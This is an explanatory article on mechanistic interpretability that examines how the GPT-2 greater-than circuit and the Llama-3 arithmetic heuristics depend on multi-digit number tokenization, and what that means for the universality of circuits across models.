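# Do arithmetic circuits in language models depend on how numbers are tokenized? A test of universality in interpretability

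## Background: circuits, number tokens and the universality hypothesis

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers look for the parts of a trained network that matter to a task and try to determine what each part does. Arithmetic suits this work well because every problem has one right answer and an experimenter can write thousands of problems that differ in a single number.

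Two studies describe in detail how language models do arithmetic. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) examined how GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models, finds a plausible end year for a war that began in 1732. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how Meta's Llama-3 model family and a few other models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". All of these models handle a number such as 68 as a single unit of text. Google's Gemma 2, Mistral AI's Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen handle one digit at a time. If the mechanisms in the two studies depend on how a model splits numbers, they are weaker evidence about language models in general than they first appear.

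### One token per forward pass

Before a language model runs, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the input into tokens, which are units of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, a digit or a group of digits. The model passes the tokens through its layers in order and produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software picks one token. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass and yields exactly one output token. To continue, the software appends the new token to the text and runs the model again.

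Tokenization affects how much of a sum's answer a model must produce in each pass. To answer 347 + 253, a model with a token for 600 must produce the whole answer in one pass. A model that writes single digits needs three passes and must determine the 6 in the first. That 6 depends on the units digits, since 347 + 252 is 599, which starts with a 5. The school method works from right to left, so each carry is calculated before it is needed, but a model that writes from left to right must account for the carries before it has written the lower digits.

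Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the vector that the model has learned for that token. Each layer then adds to it in two steps. Attention heads move information between positions: in "226 − 68 =", a head working at the equals sign can fetch information about 226 from the position where 226 stands. The layer's other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time and transforms what it finds there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the whole step as a sum (leaving out a rescaling operation):

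stream after layer ℓ = stream before layer ℓ + attention output + MLP output

Because each component only adds, researchers can take the final vector apart and ask what any one component put into it.

An MLP's output can be broken down in the same way, into a sum of contributions from its neurons, of which there are often more than ten thousand per layer. Each neuron contributes a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, a number that depends on the input. A neuron with a high activation on "226 − 68 =" therefore adds a large multiple of its vector to the stream at that point, and a neuron with zero activation adds nothing.

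### Finding a circuit and testing it

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, and a circuit for comparing years would consist of the few that the comparison depends on.

Researchers find those few components with activation patching, in which they run the model on two prompts and copy one component's activation from one run into the other. Nikankin and colleagues paired "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, with prompts such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. If the copied activation lowers the probability of 158 or raises that of 38, the component matters to the calculation; if neither probability changes, it probably does not.

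A transplanted activation affects everything downstream of it, so this experiment cannot show which route carries a component's influence. Path patching restricts the intervention to one route. Hanna and colleagues used the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and a copy with 1701 as the start year. They could then replace one MLP's direct contribution to the output with the one computed from 1701, while the next layer still received the one computed from 1732. Any shift in the predicted years must come from that MLP's direct effect on the output.

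Other tools inspect a vector without changing it. The logit lens multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix, the table of weights that turns the model's last vector into token scores. The product shows which tokens the component would promote if it acted alone; for one neuron in Llama-3, these are numbers between 150 and 180. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a quantity from a model's activations, for example the answer 158 from the residual stream at the equals sign. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a decodable form, but the model may not use it, which is why Hanna and colleagues preferred causal experiments.

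Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they measure how much of the behaviour it accounts for on its own. That share is its faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues replace the activation of every component outside the circuit with its average over many arithmetic prompts, which removes whatever the component carried about 226 and 68 in particular. They then compute

faithfulness = (C − E) / (M − E)

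where M is the full model's score for the correct answer, C the score with only the circuit intact, and E the score with every component averaged out. If M is 1.0, E is 0.2 and C is 0.9, faithfulness is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 88%. Hanna and colleagues do it differently. They feed the rest of the model the 1701 sentence, and they divide the circuit's score by the full model's without subtracting a baseline. The percentages in the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

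### How tokenizers split numbers

GPT-2's tokenizer, like most, uses byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains, this method splits a large body of text into single bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, and repeats the merge step. The finished tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to new text. The method takes no account of arithmetic, so a string of digits becomes a token if it appears often enough in the original text.

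GPT-2's tokenizer splits numbers inconsistently. According to the blog post *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023), GPT-2 has a separate token for every integer up to 521 and for 916 integers in the first ten thousand. Each year from 1930 to 2020 has its own token because these years are so common in text. Elsewhere, neighbouring numbers can split in different places: 2249 becomes 2 and 249, 2250 becomes 22 and 50, and 2251 becomes 225 and 1. A space before the number also affects how it is tokenized. In *bpe blues +*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looked at numbers with a space in front, as they usually appear in a sentence, and found that the first one to split is 362. Of the three-digit numbers, 45% were one token and the rest were two.

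Years are also tokenized unevenly, which affected the design of the GPT-2 experiment. The year 1732 is two tokens, 17 and 32, but 1700 is common enough to be one. In ordinary text, the token 17 therefore does not precede 00 in a year, so a sentence ending in "17" leads the model to continue with a token like 32 or 45, but not 00. Hanna and colleagues had to drop all single-token years from their data.

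Llama-3's tokenizer has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and it splits longer numbers into groups of three starting from the left. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a million, which becomes 100, 000 and 0. The usual way of writing 1,000,000 groups digits from the right, so each group is multiplied by a fixed power of a thousand. In Llama-3, a token's contribution depends on how many digits follow it, so the token 173 contributes 1,730 to the number 1732 and 17,300 to the number 17325.

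Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen use the simplest scheme, one token per digit. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) also lists the early Llama models in this group, so the scheme can change within a model family.

| Tokenizer | 347 | 1732 | 1000000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 347 | 17 · 32 | no fixed rule |
| Llama-3 | 347 | 173 · 2 | 100 · 000 · 0 |
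| Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen | 3 · 4 · 7 | 1 · 7 · 3 · 2 | 1 · 0 · 0 · 0 · 0 · 0 · 0 |

How GPT-2 tokenizes a million depends on which strings of zeros happened to be frequent in its tokenizer's training data. *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024) mentions 10000 as a long number with its own token, but there is no rule for inferring from this how other long numbers are tokenized.

The column for 347 matters most for comparing the models. A multi-digit tokenization can represent a number such as 347 as one token. GPT-2, Llama-3, Pythia (a family of research models from EleutherAI) and OLMo 2 (from the Allen Institute for AI) all use one. A single-digit tokenization makes every digit its own token. With multi-digit tokenization, a model can learn one vector for 347, which is available at one position from the first layer on. With single-digit tokenization, the model starts with separate vectors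 for 3, 4 and 7. The vector for 3 is the same whether the digit means three, thirty or three hundred, and attention heads have to combine information from the digits before any single position can hold the number's value.

### The universality hypothesis

Researchers who study the internals of one model usually hope that their findings apply to others. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated this as a hypothesis in *Zoom In*, an essay about networks that classify images. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that the basic units of a network are features, directions in its activations that respond to a recognisable property of the input, such as a curve at a certain angle. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third is the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

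"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" gives limited evidence for universality, which it calls anecdotal. It reports curve detectors in four well-known image networks with different architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet), along with a less obvious feature that responds to a boundary between fine and coarse texture. It says a proper demonstration would characterise several features, show that those same features and not just correlated ones form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Correlation is a serious concern because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs will often fire on the same photographs while computing different things.

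Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish strong and weak versions of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all similarly trained models. Under weak universality, models share only general principles, which each model implements with its own somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

They tested both on networks small enough to understand completely, trained to combine elements of mathematical groups. Addition modulo 113, which works like a clock face with 113 hours, is one such operation. A network that has learned it turns each number into an angle, so that *a* becomes 2π*ka*/113 for some whole number *k*, the frequency. It combines the angles of the two inputs and gives each candidate answer *c* a score proportional to

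cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

This score is highest when *c* equals *a* + *b* on the 113-hour clock. One frequency would be enough in principle, but networks add up the scores from several, which makes the right answer stand out more. Chughtai and colleagues showed that this is a special case of an algorithm that works for any finite group, and their networks learned that algorithm consistently. But even between runs that differed only in their random starting point, the networks varied considerably in which components they used (for clock addition, the frequencies), how many they used, and the order in which they learned them. Chughtai and colleagues took this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against the strong form.

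Barez and colleagues define weak and strong universality slightly differently. For them, weak universality means that models converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns, possibly with different internal representations, while strong universality requires the representations to converge too. They judge the weak form well supported and the strong form less so, partly because the usual measures of similarity between representations have proved fragile. Under either definition, two models can match at one level of description and differ at a finer one, so a claim that a mechanism transfers from one model to another is not very informative unless the level is specified.

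Interpretability could continue without universality, but researchers would have to work differently. If universality holds in the strongest sense, they can compile something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new network. If it is mostly false, they have to concentrate on a few especially important models and hope that these stop changing every year, which seems unlikely. Olah and colleagues compared this second case to a biology in which each species' cells had their own set of organelles, so that there would be little point in studying cells in general. Both case studies concern models that newer systems have long since overtaken, and a circuit in GPT-2 small is of wider interest mainly as evidence about later models. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that, without universality, researchers would do better to develop automated methods that work directly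 on the models people care about than to dissect small models by hand.

### What a change of tokens puts in doubt

Tokenization tests universality in a way that the group experiments did not. The networks in those experiments had one input symbol and one output symbol for every group element, so they all faced the task in the same form. Llama-3 and Gemma 2 face arithmetic in different forms because they split numbers into tokens differently. It is unclear whether two models with different tokenizers count as trained "in similar ways". If they do not, strong universality does not apply to them, and a difference between their circuits would not be evidence against it. Such a difference would still make it harder to apply the Llama-3 findings to Gemma 2.

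Part of the difficulty is that a description of a circuit in one model may not be applicable to a model that tokenizes numbers differently. In Llama-3, the neuron that promotes the numbers from 150 to 180 raises the scores of 31 tokens. Gemma 2 has no tokens for these numbers, so none of its neurons can be described this way. A related neuron could exist there, which might fire for the same range of results and raise the score of their shared first digit, 1. The model would then have to produce the tens digit in the next forward pass, when the 1 is already part of the input, and the units digit in the pass after that. The comparison of years changes in a similar way. After "17", GPT-2 can raise the scores of all the tokens from 33 to 99 at once. A model that writes single digits must choose a tens digit first, and that choice limits the units digit, which must exceed 2 after a 3 but can be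 anything after a 4.

The methods have the same restriction. Nikankin and colleagues kept only prompts in which both operands and the answer were single tokens. Their patching measure compares the probabilities of two answer tokens, and the logit lens produces only a ranking of the tokens in the vocabulary.

Models may be more flexible than this suggests. Zheng and colleagues tested models on text split into tokens in ways not used in training. When the text was split into single characters, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept on average 91% of its usual performance over 20 benchmarks, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 79%. So a model can handle unfamiliar tokenization in its input. But the models still wrote their answers in their usual tokens, and we can't tell from benchmark scores whether they used the same circuit as they do with the usual tokenization.

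A general description, such as "attention heads bring the operands to the last position and MLPs there compute the answer", could in principle hold for any of these models, but a description in terms of particular number tokens could not. Most of what the case studies found falls between these two levels of generality. For each finding, the questions are whether it can be restated without multi-digit tokens and, if so, whether models that use single-digit tokens actually contain it.

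## The GPT-2 greater-than circuit and its two-digit year tokens

In 2023, Hanna and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a weak model by the standards of the day, because it was small enough to analyze neuron by neuron. They looked for a mathematical task it could do and found that it could continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a plausible end year. Seven of its attention heads and four of its MLPs account for most of this ability. Nearly every step of the analysis involves the tokens from 00 to 99, sometimes only for convenience and sometimes because the finding applies only to those tokens.

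### The year-span task

The sentences all follow one template, filled in with a start year and one of 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as a siege, a dynasty or a pilgrimage. Each sentence stops after the first two digits of the end year, so any two-digit number above the last two digits of the start year is a correct next token. Hanna and colleagues call those last two digits of the start year YY, so for 1732, YY is 32.

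Tokenization limited which years *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* could use. The paper excluded years that are a single token, such as 1700 and those of the twentieth century. It also excluded the lowest and highest remaining years of each century as start years, so that every sentence had at least one right and one wrong answer that occurs as a separate token in ordinary text. The dataset has 10,000 sentences, generated from the 768 start years that were left.

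GPT-2's predictions show a sharp break at the start year. When YY is 41, the years up to 41 receive little probability and the years just after it receive a lot. Some 15 to 20 years later the probabilities drop again, presumably because few of the wars and pilgrimages in the training data lasted longer than that. Two metrics capture this behaviour:

probability difference = P(y > YY) − P(y ≤ YY)

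cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

Here p(y) is the probability of the two-digit token y, and P is the sum of these probabilities over a range of tokens. For 1732, the probability difference is the total for 33 to 99 minus the total for 00 to 32, and the cutoff sharpness is p(33) − p(31). Cutoff sharpness is meant to catch a model that ignores the start year. For example, a model that always output 99 would have a perfect probability difference but a cutoff sharpness of zero.

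GPT-2 scored 81.7% on probability difference and 6.0% on cutoff sharpness, and its most likely answer was valid every time. The cutoff sharpness score is low because it compares only two tokens out of a hundred, and the model spreads its probability over a decade or two of plausible years.

Both metrics require two-digit tokens, because p(y) is the probability of a whole two-digit number in one forward pass. Hanna and colleagues chose this setup deliberately, and they advise others who want to find circuits to use tasks that need only one forward pass and have a clearly delimited set of right and wrong answers.

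Researchers still use the greater-than task, mostly in its original form. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses it as one benchmark for a new circuit-finding method. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) still uses only start years that split into a century token and a two-digit token. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), which reports near-perfect scores for Pythia 1B and two OLMo models, counts an answer as correct only if it is a two-digit token. A good score on this version of the task is not evidence about models without two-digit tokens.

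### From the answer back to the start year

To find the components behind the predictions, Hanna and colleagues used path patching with the 01-dataset, a copy of their sentences in which every start year ends in 01. When a component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 receives input from this copy, it raises the probability of years after 01 instead. Many of those years are wrong, so the probability difference falls, and a larger fall means the patched path matters more. Changing 32 to 01 replaces one token in GPT-2 but would replace two if each digit were a separate token.

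The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. MLPs 8 to 11 and one head in layer 9 made the most important direct contributions to the token scores. (Layers are numbered from 0, so MLP 11 is the last.) But the MLPs at the end of the sentence have no direct access to the 32, which is several tokens earlier, so other components had to bring it there. To find them, the researchers patched the paths through each of the four MLPs, beginning with the last. MLP 11 depended mostly on the three MLPs before it, MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9, and MLP 9 on MLP 8 and the layer 9 head. MLP 8 depended on six more heads, in layers 5 to 8.

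These seven heads copy the start year. At the end of the sentence, they attend to the YY position, and the logit lens shows that their output promotes the token YY above every other token in the vocabulary. The information they copy comes mainly from MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0, which process the token at the YY position. Copying is easy in GPT-2 because one position holds both digits and the vocabulary has a token for the pair.

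*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) found the same connection by a different method, replacing MLPs with transcoders, which are trained to reproduce an MLP's output from a large set of features, few of which are active at once. It traced the MLP 10 features that varied most with the start year back through the layer 9 head to features of MLP 0. The MLP 0 features responded to two-digit numbers, although GPT-2 has only 100 such tokens in a vocabulary of more than 50,000.

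The four MLPs then use the copied year to promote later years. According to the logit lens, MLPs 9 and 10 promote precisely the years after YY. MLP 11 does something similar but mainly promotes roughly the first 50 years after YY, which limits how long the war can last. MLP 8 shows no such cutoff and affects the output mainly through the other MLPs. Patching its direct route to the output lowered performance by 14%, while patching its routes through later MLPs lowered it by 39%. For MLP 10, the direct route had the larger effect, at 56% compared with 16%.

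One can picture the output of MLP 10 as a table with a row for each start year and a column for each possible end year. In every row, the entries for years after the start year are positive, so the positive entries form a triangle. This part of the account depends most heavily on two-digit tokens, because each column is one such token.

When Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit's faithfulness, the probability difference was 72.7%, which they reported as 89.5% of the full model's, and the cutoff was slightly sharper than the full model's. In the reverse experiment, the circuit received the 01-dataset and the rest of the model received the real year. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, so years before the start year now got more probability than years after it, presumably because the circuit was raising the probability of years soon after 01.

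Later tests cast doubt on the circuit's exact boundaries. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) held the circuit to three strict standards, and it failed all of them. The circuit and the full model do not outperform each other equally often. When the circuit is disabled, the rest of the model keeps some information relevant to the task. About half of the circuit's connections can also be removed without any loss of faithfulness. Even so, the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour more faithfully than random circuits nine-tenths the size of the whole model.

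Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, found another way to make circuits for this task smaller. Automatic methods usually include a connection at every token position or at none. When Haklay and colleagues allowed circuits to include a connection at a single position, they needed orders of magnitude fewer connections for similar faithfulness. This was simple because every sentence in the dataset has the same number of tokens, with the same role at each position. That would remain true with single-digit tokens, since every four-digit year would be four tokens long, and the dataset would not need to exclude 1700 or the twentieth century.

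Given these results, the roles of the components are more likely to transfer to another model than the exact list of connections.

### Inside MLP 10

Hanna and colleagues separately patched the direct contribution of each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons, and most made almost no difference. Even the most important neurons do not compute greater-than on their own, and none could, because a neuron's activation only scales a fixed vector. A neuron that raises the logits of years after 50 and lowers the others does so for every start year on which it is active, but the correct cutoff changes with the start year.

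Several neurons can produce a moving cutoff if they are active for different start years. The fourth most important neuron raises the scores of late years whatever the start year is. The third contributes nothing when YY is between about 10 and 50 but has a distinct pattern for other values. The tenth lowers the scores of all years when YY is around the nineties, where few correct end years remain. The sum of the top ten neurons is a rough version of the triangle, and the sum of the top 100 or 200 is much cleaner.

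The interpretability company Goodfire later found a similar division of labour using a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers as well as their own. In its *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, one feature has an effect only for start years from about 06 to 14. It promotes end years from 10 to about 30 and suppresses later ones. Another promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the start year. In ordinary text, this second feature responds to the later years in a passage, including one in Roman numerals. A third is active just before the largest number in a series, even if the numbers are prices or percentages. Goodfire selected the features by hand from a single prompt about the year 1711, so they are examples of what GPT-2 contains and don't show how common each kind is. They do suggest that a feature can respond to a more general pattern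 than the two-digit tokens it promotes.

A neuron may be active for the right start years because GPT-2 represents the years in order, which would let the neuron respond to "late in the century" as it might to any other direction in the residual stream. Hanna and colleagues projected the input of the MLPs onto its two main dimensions and found that the start years lay along a curve from early to late. The vectors GPT-2 has learned for the two-digit tokens already have this order, except that 02 to 09 form a separate cluster.

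They could not show that the model depends on this order. Removing the two dimensions hardly changed its performance. They then removed YY from the output of the attention heads using LEACE, a method that erases all the information about a quantity that a linear probe could recover. The probability difference fell by about a fifth, from 81.7% to 64.7%, so most of the ability survived.

This does not rule out a less interesting explanation, which Hanna and colleagues take seriously, that the circuit is a lookup table. The heads would pass 32 to the MLPs, which would raise the probability of the tokens that the model has memorized as coming after 32. A memorized table of pairs of two-digit tokens would not transfer to a model that lacks those tokens, though such a model could also represent years in order and compare their positions.

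### Other prompts

If the circuit performs a general comparison, it should be active whenever the context calls for a larger number. Hanna and colleagues tested three other prompts: a war that started in 1732 and ended in "17", a luxury good with a price range from $1732 to "$17", and a rising series of years (1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, "17"). GPT-2 assigned more probability to larger numbers in all three, with a probability difference of at least 69%. When everything outside the original circuit was neutralized, GPT-2 kept 98.8% of its performance on the first prompt, 88.9% on the second, and 67.8% on the third. Adding MLP 7 and two more heads to the circuit raised the third figure to 90.3%.

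The circuit is also active where it should not be. When a prompt says that a war *ended* in 1732 and *started* in "17", GPT-2 still completes the start year with a later one. It makes the same mistake with years BC, which should count down. Path patching showed that the greater-than circuit produces both errors. The circuit also accounts for the predictions after short random series of years, where GPT-2 tends to continue upwards although nothing in the series calls for it, so the model may simply count up by default.

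Conversely, GPT-2 fails on some prompts that the circuit could solve. It always completes "17YY is smaller than 17" with YY, using other heads and MLPs. It also has trouble with decreasing series and series that require one exact answer. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorization and general mathematical ability.

These prompts vary the sentence around the comparison, and all of them end in the first digits of a number that a two-digit token can complete. The circuit therefore generalizes to some extent across contexts within GPT-2, but the experiments do not test whether it depends on how GPT-2 splits numbers.

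### The same task in single digits

What follows is a derivation from the arithmetic of the task and the rules of the tokenizers, not an experimental result. Take a model that reads and writes one digit at a time. It sees the start year as 1 · 7 · 3 · 2, the prompt ends in 1 · 7, and completing the end year takes two forward passes. Write *a* and *b* for the last two digits of the start year, and *t* and *u* for those of the end year. The end year is later if

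*t* > *a*, or *t* = *a* and *u* > *b*

The first pass has to choose *t* and the second *u*:

| Start year | Valid tens digits, first pass | Valid units digits, second pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1732 | 3 to 9 | 3 to 9 after a 3; any digit after 4 to 9 |
| 1738 | 3 to 9 | only 9 after a 3; any digit after 4 to 9 |
| 1739 | 4 to 9 | any digit |

The second pass needs to compare units digits only if the tens digits are equal. The first pass can nearly ignore the start year's units digit, because only a 9 there rules out repeating the start year's tens digit. The units digit should still affect the probabilities. If all later years in the century were equally likely, 7 of the 67 years after 1732 would fall in the 1730s, so the tens digit 3 should get a probability of about 10%. Only one of the 61 years after 1738 falls in the 1730s, so the 3 should then get less than 2%.

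The two metrics change as well. Provided that the model always writes a second digit, the probability difference becomes

P(*t* > *a*) − P(*t* < *a*) + p(*t* = *a*) × [P(*u* > *b*) − P(*u* ≤ *b*)]

where the bracket comes from the second pass, after the model has written *a* as the tens digit. For 1732, cutoff sharpness is p(33) − p(31), and both of these years begin with a 3. The metric is then p(*t* = 3) multiplied by the difference between two probabilities from the second pass. Researchers who kept to a single pass would have no way of measuring the sharp break between 31 and 33 that GPT-2 shows.

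Single-digit tokens would improve the experiment in one respect. The 01-dataset changes both digits of YY together, but with separate tokens an experimenter could change just one. If a model works in the way just described, replacing the units digit should have little effect in the first pass, except near 9, and a large effect in the second pass when the tens digits are tied.

Some of the GPT-2 circuit could survive this change. Heads could still copy the start year to the end of the sentence. They might fetch the two digits separately, or a single head might read both from the position of the 2, since attention in earlier layers can bring the 3 there. The comparison could also still be divided among neurons. No single neuron can do it under either tokenization, because each neuron writes a fixed pattern, whether over ten digits or a hundred years, and so cannot move its cutoff.

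A single-digit model could not use GPT-2's single table over 100 output tokens. It needs one set of scores for the tens digit and another for the units digit, and the second set must also depend on whether the tens digit just written equals that of the start year. GPT-2's circuit has no such check for a tie because GPT-2 writes both digits in one token. Experiments on real single-digit models, such as the 2026 comparison of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, are needed to determine whether they contain any of these parts.

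### The same task in Llama-3

The original prompt suits Llama-3 worse than it suits a single-digit model, even though Llama-3 has a token for every number from 00 to 99. Its tokenizer splits 1732 into 173 and 2. It would put any third digit in the same token as 17, so in normal text the token 17 is never followed by another digit. The prompt therefore ends where no normally tokenized year can continue it. Haklay and colleagues ran into this problem. On the same sentences, GPT-2 small was 100% accurate and Llama-3-8B was 0.0% accurate, because Llama-3 produced whitespace instead of a year.

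Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, gave Llama-3 8B the same task and reported perfect accuracy. The difference is probably due to the scoring, which counted a sentence as correct if the later years together had more probability than the earlier ones, even if the model's most likely token was in neither group. So Llama-3 seems to favour later years among two-digit tokens that it would rarely produce at that point. If that is right, some of its ability to compare years carries over to a way of splitting them that was rare or absent in its training data.

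A fairer prompt for Llama-3 would stop at "to the year". By the same reasoning as before, the first pass would choose a three-digit token, 173 or higher for a war that began in 1732 and 174 or higher for one that began in 1739. The second pass would compare units only if the first had produced 173. Hanna and colleagues tried this shorter prompt on GPT-2, which can answer with a century token or a whole year. Valid continuations received 94% of the probability of its top 100 tokens.

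Years are awkward for Llama-3 because they have four digits. With two-digit ages or prices instead, Llama-3 could make the whole comparison in one pass, much as GPT-2 does, while Gemma and Qwen would still need two. For a similar reason, when Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle looked for a circuit for simple arithmetic, they used only Llama-3 of their five models, reasoning that circuit analysis works best when the answer is a single token.

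## The Llama-3 heuristics and their single-token operands

Nikankin and colleagues studied all four basic arithmetic operations to find out whether language models calculate by a general procedure, such as working column by column, or recall answers memorized in training. They concluded that models do something in between. In Llama-3-8B, the eight-billion-parameter model they examined most closely, many neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern and raise the scores of answers that fit it. The right answer fits the most patterns, so no single neuron has to be precise. They call this mechanism a bag of heuristics.

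### One problem in four tokens

Llama-3's tokenizer splits "226 − 68 =" into four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The operands in the study range from 0 to 300, and division drops the remainder. Answers must be a single token, which excludes negative and very large results. Nikankin and colleagues gave the model no worked examples, so that the circuit would not include components that only process such examples. They searched for the circuit using only problems that the model answers correctly.

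With this format, the whole calculation takes one forward pass, and 158 has to be ready at the equals sign. To measure how much a component contributes, the researchers patched in its activation from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and calculated

E = ½ × [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

Here r is the correct answer, 158, and r′ is the other problem's answer, 38. P is a token's probability before patching, and P\* is its probability afterwards. Suppose patching lowers the probability of 158 from 90% to 60% and raises that of 38 from 0.1% to 0.2%. The first fraction is then 1, the second is 0.5, and E is 0.75. E measures relative changes, so doubling the tiny probability of 38 counts as much as halving that of 158.

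### From the operands to the equals sign

Most MLPs mattered, but few attention heads did. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed twenty. Three heads are used in all four operations, and each copies information from one position to the equals sign. In the running example, a head in layer 16 copies 226, one in layer 15 copies 68, and one in layer 2 copies the minus sign.

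The first MLP adds information to these operands before they are copied. One of its neurons is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. The MLP can detect these properties because each operand is a single token with its own vector.

Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether the three heads copy anything besides the token they attend to. For each head, they blocked all earlier attention into the position it reads from, so that no information from the rest of the prompt could reach that position. The circuit worked as well as before. This result probably depends on tokenization. Llama-3 encodes 68 as a single token, so that token alone is enough to identify the number. If 6 and 8 were separate tokens, the same intervention would prevent information about the 6 from reaching the position of the 8.

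The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations and was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90. The underlying score is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. If the correct answer, 158, had a logit of 19 and 157 had a logit of 20, the score would be 0.95 even though the model would answer wrongly. A faithfulness of 0.96 therefore does not mean that the circuit solves 96% of the problems.

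To find out where the answer first appears, the researchers trained a linear probe at every layer and position to pick it out of 1,000 candidates. The probes were accurate only at the equals sign from layer 16 of 32 onwards. Since the circuit has hardly any attention heads in those layers, the MLPs there presumably produce the answer.

When the researchers patched the neurons in these MLPs one at a time, very few had a large effect. Keeping the 200 most important neurons in each layer (roughly 1.5%), or 3,200 across 16 layers, and replacing the rest with their average activations was enough for high faithfulness. The researchers selected these neurons separately for each operation, and the sets for two operations overlap by 54% on average.

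Sparsity like this also occurs outside arithmetic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons account almost entirely for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The evidence for heuristics therefore has to come from what the arithmetic neurons respond to, rather than from how few there are.

### Patterns and the answers they promote

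Nikankin and colleagues describe each neuron by its key (the input weights that determine when it is active) and its value (the vector it writes). They plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of operands to see what its key responds to, and applied the logit lens to its value.

The layer-24 neuron that promotes the numbers from 150 to 180 is highly active on subtraction problems with results in that range, so its key and value match. Nikankin and colleagues call this a direct heuristic. In an indirect heuristic, the neuron usually responds to one operand, and its value need not promote plausible answers. One neuron in layer 16 is active when the second operand ends in 8, as 68 does, but the tokens it promotes most include 369, 271 and 761. Later neurons presumably use its output as information about the operand.

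The main types of heuristic all apply to the running example:

| Type | The neuron is active when | Example in 226 − 68 = 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Operand range | an operand lies in a certain interval | 226 is between 200 and 250 |
| Result range | the result lies in a certain interval | 158 is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | 158 leaves 3 when divided by 5 |
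| Digit pattern | certain digits of an operand or the result match a template | 158 has a 5 in the tens place |

Two rarer types respond to identical operands and, in division, to a small set of unrelated results.

A few imprecise patterns can single out one number. There are 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180, and 16 of them are even. Of these, only 158, 168 and 178 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and only 158 has a 5 in the tens place. Each neuron only adds to the scores of the numbers it promotes, so the model doesn't eliminate candidates this way. But 158 fits all four patterns and 168 only three, so 158 scores higher if the neurons contribute about equally.

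Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program to classify the neurons. Take the heuristic for subtraction results between 150 and 180. With operands up to 300, about 4,200 of the 45,000 subtraction problems have such a result. The program takes the 4,200 problems on which a neuron is most active, and if at least 60% of them have a result in that range, the neuron counts as an example of the heuristic. For direct heuristics, the program instead ranks the problems by the activation multiplied by the logit that the neuron's value gives to the correct answer. A neuron can match several heuristics, and 91% of the top neurons for each operation matched at least one.

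The 60% threshold is much stricter for narrow patterns than for broad ones. A neuron unrelated to the range from 150 to 180 would overlap with it by about 9% by chance. The chance overlap rises to about 50% for a pattern such as "the first operand is even", which about half of all problems satisfy. The 91% is therefore better evidence that most of these neurons have recognisable patterns than that every label is right.

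### Removing the heuristics

In the first of two knockout experiments, the researchers removed one heuristic at a time by setting the activations of all its neurons to zero. They tested the model on 200 problems it had previously solved, 100 that satisfied the heuristic's condition and 100 that did not. If the condition was an even first operand, for example, "226 − 68 =" would satisfy it. Accuracy on the problems that satisfied the condition fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and it generally fell less on the others.

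The researchers give two reasons why the drop was not larger. Some neurons miss many of the problems that their heuristic should cover, and each problem depends on several heuristics, so the others still support the right answer.

The second experiment tested individual problems. For "226 − 68 =", for example, the researchers listed the heuristics that apply to 226, 68 and 158, then removed the neurons that best matched them. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. The researchers could therefore predict from the numbers alone which neurons a problem would depend on.

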